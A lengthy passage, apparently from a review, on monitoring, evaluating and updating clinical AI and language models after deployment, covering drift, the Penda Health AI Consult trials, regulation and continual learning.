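Comparing predictions with outcomes too early produces a false alarm. Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts that 110 of 1,000 patients discharged on the same day will be readmitted within 30 days, and that the readmissions are spread evenly over that period. After ten days, about 37 patients have been readmitted. A monitor that counts everyone else as not readmitted will show a rate of 3.7% against a prediction of 11%, so the model will appear to overestimate risk threefold. The monitor should include only patients whose 30 days have passed.

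Small hospitals also have to wait for enough cases. A hospital with 150 readmissions a year needs eight months to collect about 100, enough to estimate the overall level of risk to within 20%, and then another month to follow up the last patients. If a model's predicted risks became a quarter too high in January, the hospital might not see this clearly until autumn.

Inputs can be monitored without waiting for outcomes. *From prediction to practice* describes a decision-tree model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The model's AUROC was 0.61 in a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments, compared with 0.65 at validation. Its most influential input was the reason for the appointment. In the years before 2020, that reason was "None Given" for 13% to 15% of appointments, but the share had fallen to between 5% and 6% by the time the hospital began acting on the predictions.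 A weekly count of "None Given" entries would have revealed the change without attendance data. It would not have shown how much the change mattered, and the mix of scans also shifted over the same years.

For a model that reads notes, useful measures would include the share of patients with no signed note at prediction time, the typical length of notes, and the share of notes that contain the expected headings. Changes in these measures would reveal a new template or a broken feed, but not a new treatment that changes patients' risk without changing the wording of their notes.

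Monitoring many inputs also creates false alarms. A hospital that tests 100 inputs every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get about five alarms a week when nothing has changed. Even a real change in the inputs does not mean that accuracy has fallen. Input monitoring is therefore best for deciding where to look, and it is best to confirm a drop in accuracy against outcomes before altering the model, unless the data feed has plainly failed.

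### When the supplier changes the model

Kopanitsa could assume that the models stayed the same while the records changed, but a hospital that sends its notes to a provider's general-purpose model often can't assume this. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term service drift for changes in a model's behaviour that follow unannounced updates by its provider. Such drift can affect even a task whose content never changes.

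A model can change substantially between versions with the same name. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about mental health research, that "GPT-4" has referred to several models. Between the March and June 2023 versions, accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, which is no better than guessing if half the numbers were prime. This shows that an update can sharply reduce one ability, but not that clinical accuracy fell by as much. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* is closer to medicine, and it reports different scores for two 2024 releases of Claude 3.5 that Anthropic sold under one name.

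Asking a model the same questions once on each of two dates can exaggerate drift. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed its answers to 25.5% of the questions on a radiology training exam when researchers asked them again several months later. Some of those changes may be random, because a language model can answer the same question differently within a minute. To measure drift, a team would have to ask the questions several times on each date and measure how much more the answers vary between dates than within a single date.

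A hospital can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one, or by running an open model on its own computers. But a dated version is available only until the supplier withdraws it, and a hospital that buys a finished product may have no say in which model it uses. According to *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, local teams often can't reliably detect silent version changes. The paper proposes running a fixed panel of test cases at regular intervals, much as laboratories run control samples through their machines.

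The panel has to be large enough to detect the changes that matter. Suppose a model answers the same 100 cases before and after an update, and five answers change from right to wrong while none improve. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go in the same direction about once in 16 times. A panel of 100 cases can therefore reveal a severe decline but can easily miss a loss of two or three percentage points of accuracy.

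Running a panel of test cases alongside live monitoring helps a hospital find the cause of a problem. Because the panel cases never change, a lower score on them suggests a change in the model or its instructions. If the panel score holds steady while accuracy on live notes falls, the cause is more likely a local change in patients, templates or practice. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends distinguishing these two kinds of change because they may require different checks. It also advises laboratories to document the exact version they validated and reassess performance after any substantive update.

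Monitoring designed for older prediction models tracks one task at a time, on the assumption that accuracy will decline as new patients diverge from the training data. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that this assumption does not suit general models, because no one trained them on a hospital's labelled records. The paper expects their performance to vary with the instructions, medical knowledge, culture and setting, and proposes monitoring capabilities instead of single tasks. This could save a great deal of work in a hospital that uses one model for dozens of purposes. But the immunotherapy system used a general model without fine-tuning and still scored worse on newer notes, so a test of how well a model reads notes would have to include current notes from the hospital that uses it.

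*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes an arrangement in which developers track drift and system stability, while hospitals track safety in their own workflows. According to the paper, complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to give sufficient warning, and data held in separate organisations may limit monitoring. For example, if a supplier updates a model without telling the hospital, the supplier knows when the model changed but does not see patients' outcomes, while the hospital sees the outcomes but does not know the date of the change.

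Hospitals have little practical guidance on monitoring models after deployment. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that many of them recommend monitoring, but that practical standards for what to measure, how often to review it and what result should trigger action are still incomplete. It cites a survey of frameworks for introducing AI into healthcare, in which 84% of the frameworks covered planning and only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

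## Clinicians using the models: trials, pilots and the requirements of integration

A patient benefits from a deployed model only if a clinician sees the output, the output is right, the clinician acts differently because of it, and the change helps. Most studies with clinicians measure only one or two of these steps, and success at an early step does not guarantee success at a later one.

### How much clinicians use the tools

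Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant that a Belgian university hospital built into its Epic record system. The assistant runs on the hospital's own computers and uses Qwen3-235B, an open general-purpose model. Before answering a question, it retrieves relevant passages from the patient's file, hospital documents and medical literature.

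In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 64% of them used it daily. They mostly wanted summaries, facts from the file or draft notes. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations over five months, or about three per user per month, compared with 17 in the pilot. The pilot physicians were probably keener than most, and some later users may have joined late in the five months, so enthusiasm probably fell less than these averages did. More than half of the clinicians still used the assistant at least weekly.

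Users also sent less feedback after the hospital-wide launch than during the pilot. Yuksel concludes that people report less once a tool becomes routine, and that hospitals need automatic monitoring in addition to user feedback. Otherwise, a hospital that counts complaints could mistake a drop in reporting for an improvement in the tool.

Stanford Health Care's similar tool, ChatEHR, had 1,450 users among roughly 7,000 eligible clinicians in mid-January 2026, according to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a four-week pilot in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The tool proved safe to introduce, but clinicians' use of it declined over the four weeks. A pilot this short can therefore overestimate long-term use, especially if the hospital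 reports only an average.

The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most of the patients. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which gave clinicians a language model's feedback on the current visit when they clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that they did so in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months. By the third month, usage was 80.6% at one clinic and 40.7% at another, although both had the same software and employer.

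In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs automatically at every visit. Clicks no longer measured usage, so Penda had to find out whether clinicians read the advice and acted on it.

### Errors that clinicians catch and miss

A clinician who checks a model's output is supposed to catch its mistakes. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, studied this at NYU Langone, the health system that built NYUTron. A generative tool inside Epic drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports the results for 100 general medicine admissions. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians. Senior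 doctors who later reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts.

Here, light editing was associated with more errors, probably because fluent text gives a tired reader few reasons to check it. Hospitals often take light editing as a sign that a draft was good, but they should compare a sample of signed notes with the patient record rather than rely on the number of edits.

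Stanford tried drafts of the same kind with 11 doctors on one general ward for ten weeks. The system emailed each doctor a draft overnight, which they could use, edit or ignore. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the researchers found minimal safety risk and a possible reduction in burnout, but only modest savings in measured time. The doctors reported the safety problems, so the results would not include any errors they overlooked.

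Penda's own quality team audited 100 random responses from the first version of AI Consult and judged none of them harmful. Only 99 cases were usable, so a true rate of harm of up to about 3% is still plausible. In the later randomised trial of the automatic version, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% as plainly unsafe and inappropriate.

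The 1.1% rate is low, but Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day. If a third of visits produced a serious alert, the network would rely on its clinicians to reject about four unsafe alerts every day.

### Decisions at 15 Nairobi clinics

Before the trial, Penda studied how the automatic version affected clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, yellow puts a bell on the screen that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it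 as it is.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The two groups covered 39,579 visits in total, though the paper's summary gives 39,849. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 random visits without knowing which group each came from, and a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a clinical error. The table covers visits from 1 March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the reductions and the numbers of visits per avoided error that the paper reports.

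| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

These are large effects for a tool that costs a few cents per visit. However, the ratings are noisy. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it does not account for the result.

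The more serious doubt is that the physicians reviewing care saw only the written record, which AI Consult also checks. If an alert points out a missing detail and the clinician adds it, the record improves even if the patient's care does not. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where fuller notes would help most. But clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medicine less often, which is harder to attribute to better notes alone.

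Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The tool came from the same company, so GPT-4.1 may simply have given better ratings to records that met a similar model's criteria. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then assessed the plans without relying on the notes or knowing which plan had used the model. Laboratory tests for common conditions gave a further check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The study compares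 plans for the same patient before and after the feedback, so differences between patients cannot distort the comparison. Because the physician treated every patient, the study cannot show whether following the plans makes patients healthier, only how the plans compare in quality.

### What made Nairobi clinicians act on alerts

At first, many clinicians with AI Consult acknowledged the red pop-ups and carried on. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of at least one part of the record was red. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran the same checks and stored the results without showing them. Early on, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups.

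Penda then began coaching its staff. Experienced colleagues showed examples of useful alerts, and each clinician received their own rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and by 12.7% afterwards. Coaching probably accounts for some of this improvement, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts during the first month, so the study can't separate these causes.

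Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering alerts. The share of visits in which at least one part of the record was red at the first check fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% without it.

A clinician who treats a green result as approval would miss many of the problems that a physician would see. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended red for treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about the same after a red result (29%) as after a green one (31%).

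### Treatment failure in a randomised trial

In the rollout, patients whose clinicians had the tool did not report clearly better results than the others. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the callers reached fewer than four in ten patients.

Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Physicians who also did not know the assignments decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

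Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were about 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this benefit was not statistically significant.

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted figure favours the tool. This can happen if treatment fails more often at some clinics, because the groups had very different numbers of patients at some of them. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another supplied 90 and 585. Comparing patients within clinics is the better method, and the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the apparent benefit depends on that adjustment, which is another reason to be cautious about it.

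The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was an ambitious effect to expect. Suppose 20 in 1,000 patients have a treatment failure and better care at the first visit could prevent half of these. If the tool raises an alert for half of the preventable cases, and clinicians respond well to three-quarters of the alerts, it prevents about four failures per 1,000 patients. Under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and differences between clinicians, detecting that effect would take about 50,000 patients. The result therefore rules out a dramatic benefit but not a useful one. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

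The physicians who reviewed 2,000 records from the trial again preferred those of clinicians with the tool, for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the tool made no detectable difference to whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, or to the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool. The model cost four cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and supporting the software. The panel found no serious adverse event that the tool had caused, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

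Several features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Penda did nothing extra to encourage use, whereas the earlier rollout relied on coaching. That rollout ended only four days before the trial began, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks learning to avoid triggering the tool's alerts. Penda also already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so it had less room to improve than an ordinary clinic. For the same reason, the results are weak evidence about rural or public clinics, where the need is greater but the records and support are often worse.

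Staff and patients accepted the tool. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) interviewed Penda staff about it for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Agweyu and colleagues report that the clinical officers saw it as an aid that left them in charge. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both.

### Connecting a model to live care

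A live model can use only what staff have entered when it runs. Some Penda clinicians were used to seeing the patient first and typing afterwards, so a patient might collect the medicines before the software could check the prescription. Penda had to coach them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some. A test on finished records cannot reveal this problem, because those records already contain the note and the prescription. Before going live, a hospital should measure when staff enter each input, and test the model on records that contain only what had been entered by the time of the decision.

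The software also has to run early enough for the clinician to act on its advice. Penda first tried running AI Consult when the patient moved to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Running the check when the clinician left a field solved this but could cause a loop. If a red pop-up about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing, acknowledging it counted as leaving the current field, so the software checked an unfinished note and could open another pop-up. Penda found the loop in testing and removed it.

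At Penda, the person who receives the alert also makes the decision, but in a hospital these are often different people. NYUTron's software was set up to email the doctor who signed the discharge summary, but that doctor may never see the patient again. A readmission warning would be more useful to a nurse who can phone the patient or arrange a home visit.

#### Keeping alerts tolerable

Checking five parts of a record at every visit increases false alarms, just as scoring one patient repeatedly does. To keep false red results to fewer than 10% of visits, each check can produce one only about 2% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

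Penda controlled the number of alerts mainly by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples. Missing vital signs always produced a red alert, because a clinician can't make a sound diagnosis without them. Alerts about gaps in the patient's history were reasonable, but there were so many at first that Penda relaxed the rule. Penda also stopped alerts about tests that its clinics didn't offer. These choices suit Penda's staff, equipment and guidelines, so another organisation that adopted AI Consult would have to find its own settings. Like NYUTron's, a good score at Penda would not transfer with the software.

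#### An action for every output

Each AI Consult alert includes an action the clinician can take at once, such as measuring a temperature or removing an antibiotic. NYUTron's live run had no planned response to a warning.

Evidence from AI tools, most of them not language models, supports linking outputs to actions. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, found a clear difference between decision support built into clinical work and passive alerts. In one American study of 20,506 patients, a model's predictions prompted clinicians to talk to seriously ill patients about their wishes, and the share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a system that detects a type of heart attack in real time and shortens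 the wait for the procedure that reopens the artery. In both cases the alert leads to one well-defined step. Feedback on any part of any visit is harder to connect to a single step, which may partly explain why its benefit is harder to measure.

#### Logs of what clinicians did

A record of which alerts clinicians accepted or rejected does not show whether their decisions were justified. In the trial, the expert panel reviewed clinicians' responses to the 1,000 serious alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had rejected the advice entirely in 232 cases, so they must have followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the unjustified cases, which would count as successes in a log that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden".

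The "left in red" rate has other weaknesses. An alert can stay red because the clinician never saw it, didn't read it or had a good reason to disagree, and a hospital would respond differently to each. The model also checks whether its own alert has been resolved, so a clinician can clear it by typing text that passes the model's check. Ranking clinicians by this rate encourages them to do this and to follow the small share of alerts that are unsafe. It would be safer to log the record before and after each alert, with a short reason for any refusal, and to have physicians review a random sample of accepted and rejected alerts.

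In Penda's control group, the tool checked records without showing clinicians its alerts. Between 45% and 50% of those visits had a red result at the first check, but only about 40% ended red, because clinicians often fill gaps as they complete a record. Without the control group, Penda would have credited the tool with these corrections.

#### When the software fails

AI Consult worked well in testing but slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once. Penda discovered this only by watching staff at work, then rebuilt the code until an answer took less than three seconds on average. An earlier design showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished.

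If a laboratory feed stops or the model does not respond, the screen should state that no check took place, because a blank space looks the same as a patient with no problems. Staff also need a fallback, such as simple rules that still work when an outside supplier's service is down. Before it used language models, Penda had built decision trees into its record system as reminders for common conditions. Together with other quality work, they had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. To predict readmission, a hospital could return to the LACE score, which staff can calculate by hand.

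Access settings can also fail. During the trial, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some clinicians in the control group, affecting 45 visits. Penda could notice and correct the error only because the system logged who had received the tool. A hospital could use the same logs to identify patients affected by a faulty version.

### When decision-support software is a medical device

Regulators treat these tools differently from country to country. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial needed ethical approval but no device authorisation.

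In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that category. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record, and give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

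The last condition is the hardest for language models to meet. AI Consult is more likely to meet it because it gives a reason that the clinician can compare with the notes on the screen. NYUTron gives only a percentage, and a doctor can't tell which of the first 400 words of a summary produced it. A written explanation doesn't guarantee that a model meets the condition, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exclusion.

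The European Union has no general exemption for software whose advice a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment of disease. Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class is IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A hospital that builds its own software can use it under lighter rules if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A readmission score or a sepsis alert falls under Rule 11 fairly clearly, whereas a tool that only finds and displays passages from the record may not be a device at all.

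Responsibility for tools inside American record systems is less settled. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy has published a draft bill to clarify whether the FDA or the federal office for health information technology oversees AI tools in healthcare. A recent federal rule removed some disclosure requirements for certified record systems. Epic has said it will keep giving customers documentation about its AI and tools for evaluating it, but a hospital that depends on this information would be wise to require it in the contract.

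## Updating a model after release

A hospital that finds its model losing accuracy can respond in several ways, which differ greatly in cost and risk. It should check the data feed first. In the four Russian systems that Kopanitsa followed, calibration fell as inputs went missing or arrived late. If the hospital adjusts its model to a broken feed, it will have to reverse the adjustment once the feed is repaired. It may also leave the model unchanged, since many changes in the data do little harm.

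### From a new threshold to a new model

The table lists the responses in rising order of intervention. Retrieval comes last because it leaves the model itself alone.

| Response | Data it needs | What it can correct | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Recent predictions, plus outcomes if the aim is a fixed recall | Too many or too few alerts | Little, but the displayed risks stay wrong |
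| Recalibrate | About 100 recent outcomes for the overall level, more for the slope | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Can disguise a fault in the feed |
| Fine-tune on local data | Hundreds or thousands of recent labelled cases | Unfamiliar wording, changed local relations | Earlier abilities, calibration |
| Retrain from scratch | The old training data and the recent data | Poor ranking of patients | Any behaviour that earlier tests had established |
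| Change what the model retrieves | Current documents, no labels | Outdated facts and guidance | Answers that relied on the old documents |

Moving the threshold and correcting the predicted risks can flag the same patients, but only the correction gives the doctor an accurate percentage. When readmissions fall from 11% to 5% and nothing else changes, the predicted odds need to be multiplied by 0.43, as in the earlier example. Without this correction, a patient with a real risk of 7% has a predicted risk of 15%. A hospital that wants to flag everyone above a real risk of 7% can therefore raise the threshold to 15%, or correct the risks and leave the threshold at 7%.

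Recalibration is often enough to update a clinical prediction model. Guan and colleagues cite a comparison of five update methods in which simple recalibration often did as well as more complex ones. In another study they cite, the type of update depended on how severe the decline was, and only major shifts needed full retraining. Guan and colleagues present neither study as a test of language models. A single correction also adjusts every patient's risk in the same way. If a model overestimates risk in neurology and underestimates it in general medicine, recalibration can make the hospital's average right but leave the estimates for both departments wrong.

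Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the old threshold and calibration no longer apply and the hospital has to set both again. It gave ClinicLLM its best results at the smaller New York hospitals, but in Chicago it improved two predictions and made two others worse. Retraining from scratch changes the model more, and can change the answers for individual patients even if the average score stays the same. For example, if the old and new models each flag 450 of 1,000 patients but only 400 are flagged by both, 100 patients get a different answer.

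Staff can update a generative model that retrieves documents before it answers, such as the Belgian hospital's assistant, by changing those documents. When a dosing guideline changes, they can replace it the same day, without labelling data or retraining the model. This does not help a model that misreads a new note template, and it does not improve the calibration of a risk score. The assistant may also keep retrieving an old version that nobody deleted. A change to the document library can alter answers as much as a change to the model's weights, so it needs testing too.

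Two less common methods also avoid ordinary retraining. Test-time adaptation, which Guan and colleagues review, adjusts a model during use with unlabelled data from the patients it is scoring. It needs no outcomes, but the hospital is then using a model that differs from the one it tested. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses structured patient data to write a prediction rule as readable program code, then revises the code when the available measurements change. A clinician can inspect each revision, which nobody can do with changes to millions of hidden weights. The paper tested this updating in a simulation.

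### How new training erases old abilities

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the examples it is given. If those examples are all recent, nothing in the calculation penalises new errors on older kinds of case, and the adjustments can overwrite parameters that earlier abilities depended on, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model that a hospital updates on one winter's admissions may become less accurate for future patients with a rare disease that did not appear that winter.

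Replay counters this by mixing stored older examples into the new training. In the usual version, if *s* is the number of datasets so far, including the current one, the model minimises

loss = (1/s) × error on new data + (1 − 1/s) × error on stored data

When a model is updated with replay, stored and new examples count equally at the second hospital, but by the tenth the stored examples carry 90% of the weight. The model can then overfit them if there are only a few. Replay also requires keeping old patient records, which privacy rules or contracts may forbid.

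Regularisation keeps the parameters close to their old values. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), protects the parameters that mattered most:

loss = error on new data + λ × Σ ½ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter *i*, θᵢ is its new value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old performance was to that parameter. If one parameter has an F of 10 and another 0.1, changing the first by a given amount adds 100 times as much to the penalty as changing the second by the same amount. A simpler method, L2 regularisation, leaves out F and penalises changes to all parameters equally.

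Adapters are small sets of extra parameters added to a model. Developers freeze the original network and train a separate adapter for each task or hospital. Training a new adapter doesn't change the earlier ones, so it doesn't erase what the model learned before, but the software has to select the right adapter for each case.

### Ten biomedical tasks in sequence

In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these remedies on ten public collections of biomedical text. The tasks include answering questions about research abstracts, checking health claims, finding interactions between drugs, and assigning topics to papers about COVID-19. The team trained T5-base, a general language model with 222 million parameters, on the tasks one after another in eight different orders, and scored it on all ten at the end of each sequence.

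| Method | Average accuracy at the end, range over eight orders |
|---|---|
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 19–36% |
| Low-rank updates (O-LoRA) | 35–48% |
| EWC | 41–56% |
| L2 regularisation | 52–70% |
| Replay, five stored examples per task | 58–64% |
| GEM, which blocks updates that would raise the error on stored examples | 67–74% |
| Separate adapters | 72–73% |
| Joint training on all ten tasks at once | 75–77% |

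With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 32 to 58 points between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence. Adapters came within a few points of joint training regardless of task order. O-LoRA trains even fewer parameters than the adapters but led to far more forgetting, so training few parameters does not by itself prevent forgetting.

Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that regularisation gives limited benefit fits EWC better than L2. L2 beat EWC in all eight task orders and averaged 59%, almost the same as replay's 60%. However, L2's scores depended heavily on task order, so a developer who tried only one order could have rated it anywhere from well below replay to well above it.

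Joint training also took less computing time than one might expect. It took about twice as long as plain fine-tuning on T5-base and about six times as long on a model with four billion parameters, while the replay methods took roughly four to nine times as long. The benchmark uses at most 1,000 training examples per task, so retraining on all of them takes little computing. A hospital with millions of notes would need more, but if it is allowed to keep its old data, these results are a reason to estimate how much computing full retraining would take before choosing a more complex method.

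The methods ranked differently on different models. In one order with shorter training, GEM scored 69% on T5-base but 38% on Qwen-0.6B, a small generative model. Larger models forgot less with most methods. The largest model tested had only four billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

#### How far this carries over to hospitals

Models may forget less in a hospital than on MedCL-Bench. The benchmark switches between tasks with different sets of answers, and a model that has just learned to reply "yes" or "no" may stop using the labels of an earlier task. A readmission model keeps the same question and the same two answers from year to year, while the patients and notes change. MedCL-Bench also contains no hospital notes, and it measures accuracy but not calibration.

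The adapters' advantage comes partly from the experimental design, which identifies the task for each test question. A hospital can easily keep one adapter for predicting readmission and another for extracting drug names. Separate adapters for 2025 and 2026 are less useful, because a patient admitted in 2027 belongs to neither year.

Just before training on a new task, a model already fine-tuned on other tasks was on average 20 to 35 points less accurate on the new one than the original, untuned model. The drop occurred with every method for which the team could measure it, including adapters. Fine-tuning for one purpose can therefore damage abilities that nobody was trying to change, which is especially worrying for a hospital that uses one general model for many jobs. The hospital would notice the damage only if it tested those abilities too.

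### Forgetting on real patient records

Studies on hospital records mostly use measurements and coded data. In *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 17 kinds of intensive care measurement from MIMIC-III, a Boston dataset, then continued training them on data from hospitals in one of four US regions. The table shows the average of the Boston and new-region scores, given as a range across the four regions. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

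| Training | Identifying 25 conditions (AUROC) | Death in hospital (AUROC) | Remaining stay (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston only, tested in Boston | 0.763 | 0.836 | 0.331 |
| Then plain fine-tuning | 0.661–0.677 | 0.846–0.853 | 0.036–0.095 |
| Then EWC | 0.658–0.679 | 0.846–0.863 | 0.144–0.198 |
| Then replay | 0.718–0.728 | 0.855–0.874 | 0.170–0.230 |
| Then replay and EWC combined | 0.722–0.744 | 0.860–0.877 | 0.177–0.227 |

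Mortality prediction needed little protection, but performance on the other two tasks dropped sharply. Replay helped more than EWC on both of those tasks. Mortality prediction also transferred well between hospitals in Chicago.

The averages do not show how much of each fall was due to forgetting, because the new region may have been harder. Differences in labelling probably contributed too. Coronary artery disease appears in 32% of the Boston stays but in only 1% to 4% of those in the four regions, a gap too wide to come mainly from differences in illness. A model fine-tuned on the new labels learns that the diagnosis is rare, as it is in those hospitals' records but not in Boston's.

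There was less forgetting in a study of sepsis. In *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) trained one model on 104,322 intensive care patients from San Diego, two hospital systems in Atlanta, and Boston, in turn. With plain fine-tuning, the AUROC at the second hospital fell from 0.93 to 0.90 by the end of training, and precision at the first fell from 37% to 31% at a fixed threshold. A method that combined replay with EWC kept the AUROC at 0.93 and raised the precision to 39%.

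The team replayed the outputs of the network's first layer instead of patients' raw measurements, so no hospital had to send its original records to the next. This reduces the privacy problem but does not remove it, because each stored output still describes one patient.

Whether such forgetting matters depends on who owns the model. A hospital in Atlanta loses nothing if its copy gets worse in San Diego, unless its rare cases resemble San Diego's common ones. But the decline matters to a company that sells one version to hospitals in both cities. Giving every hospital its own version avoids this conflict, but someone must then test and maintain each one.

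The Toronto study by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, is closer to what one hospital group would do over time. It covers 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven hospitals from 2010 to 2020, and the model predicts death within two weeks. A detector that did not use patient outcomes compared the model's recent outputs with earlier ones and triggered an update when the difference was large enough. The updates improved predictions during the first months of the pandemic.

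The detector's alarms did not always match what staff might have expected. It found no shift after two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, but it did find shifts when the number of patients given two other blood tests changed. After one of these changes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Updating the model requires data on patient outcomes, which the detector does not need.

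### When a successful warning spoils the next model's data

A deployed model changes the records used to train its successor. Suppose 100 patients show the same warning signs, and 40 of them will deteriorate without early treatment. The model flags all 100, staff treat them, and only 10 deteriorate. A new model trained on these records will give such patients a risk of 10%. If the ward acts only on risks above 20%, the next 100 such patients get no early treatment and 40 of them deteriorate.

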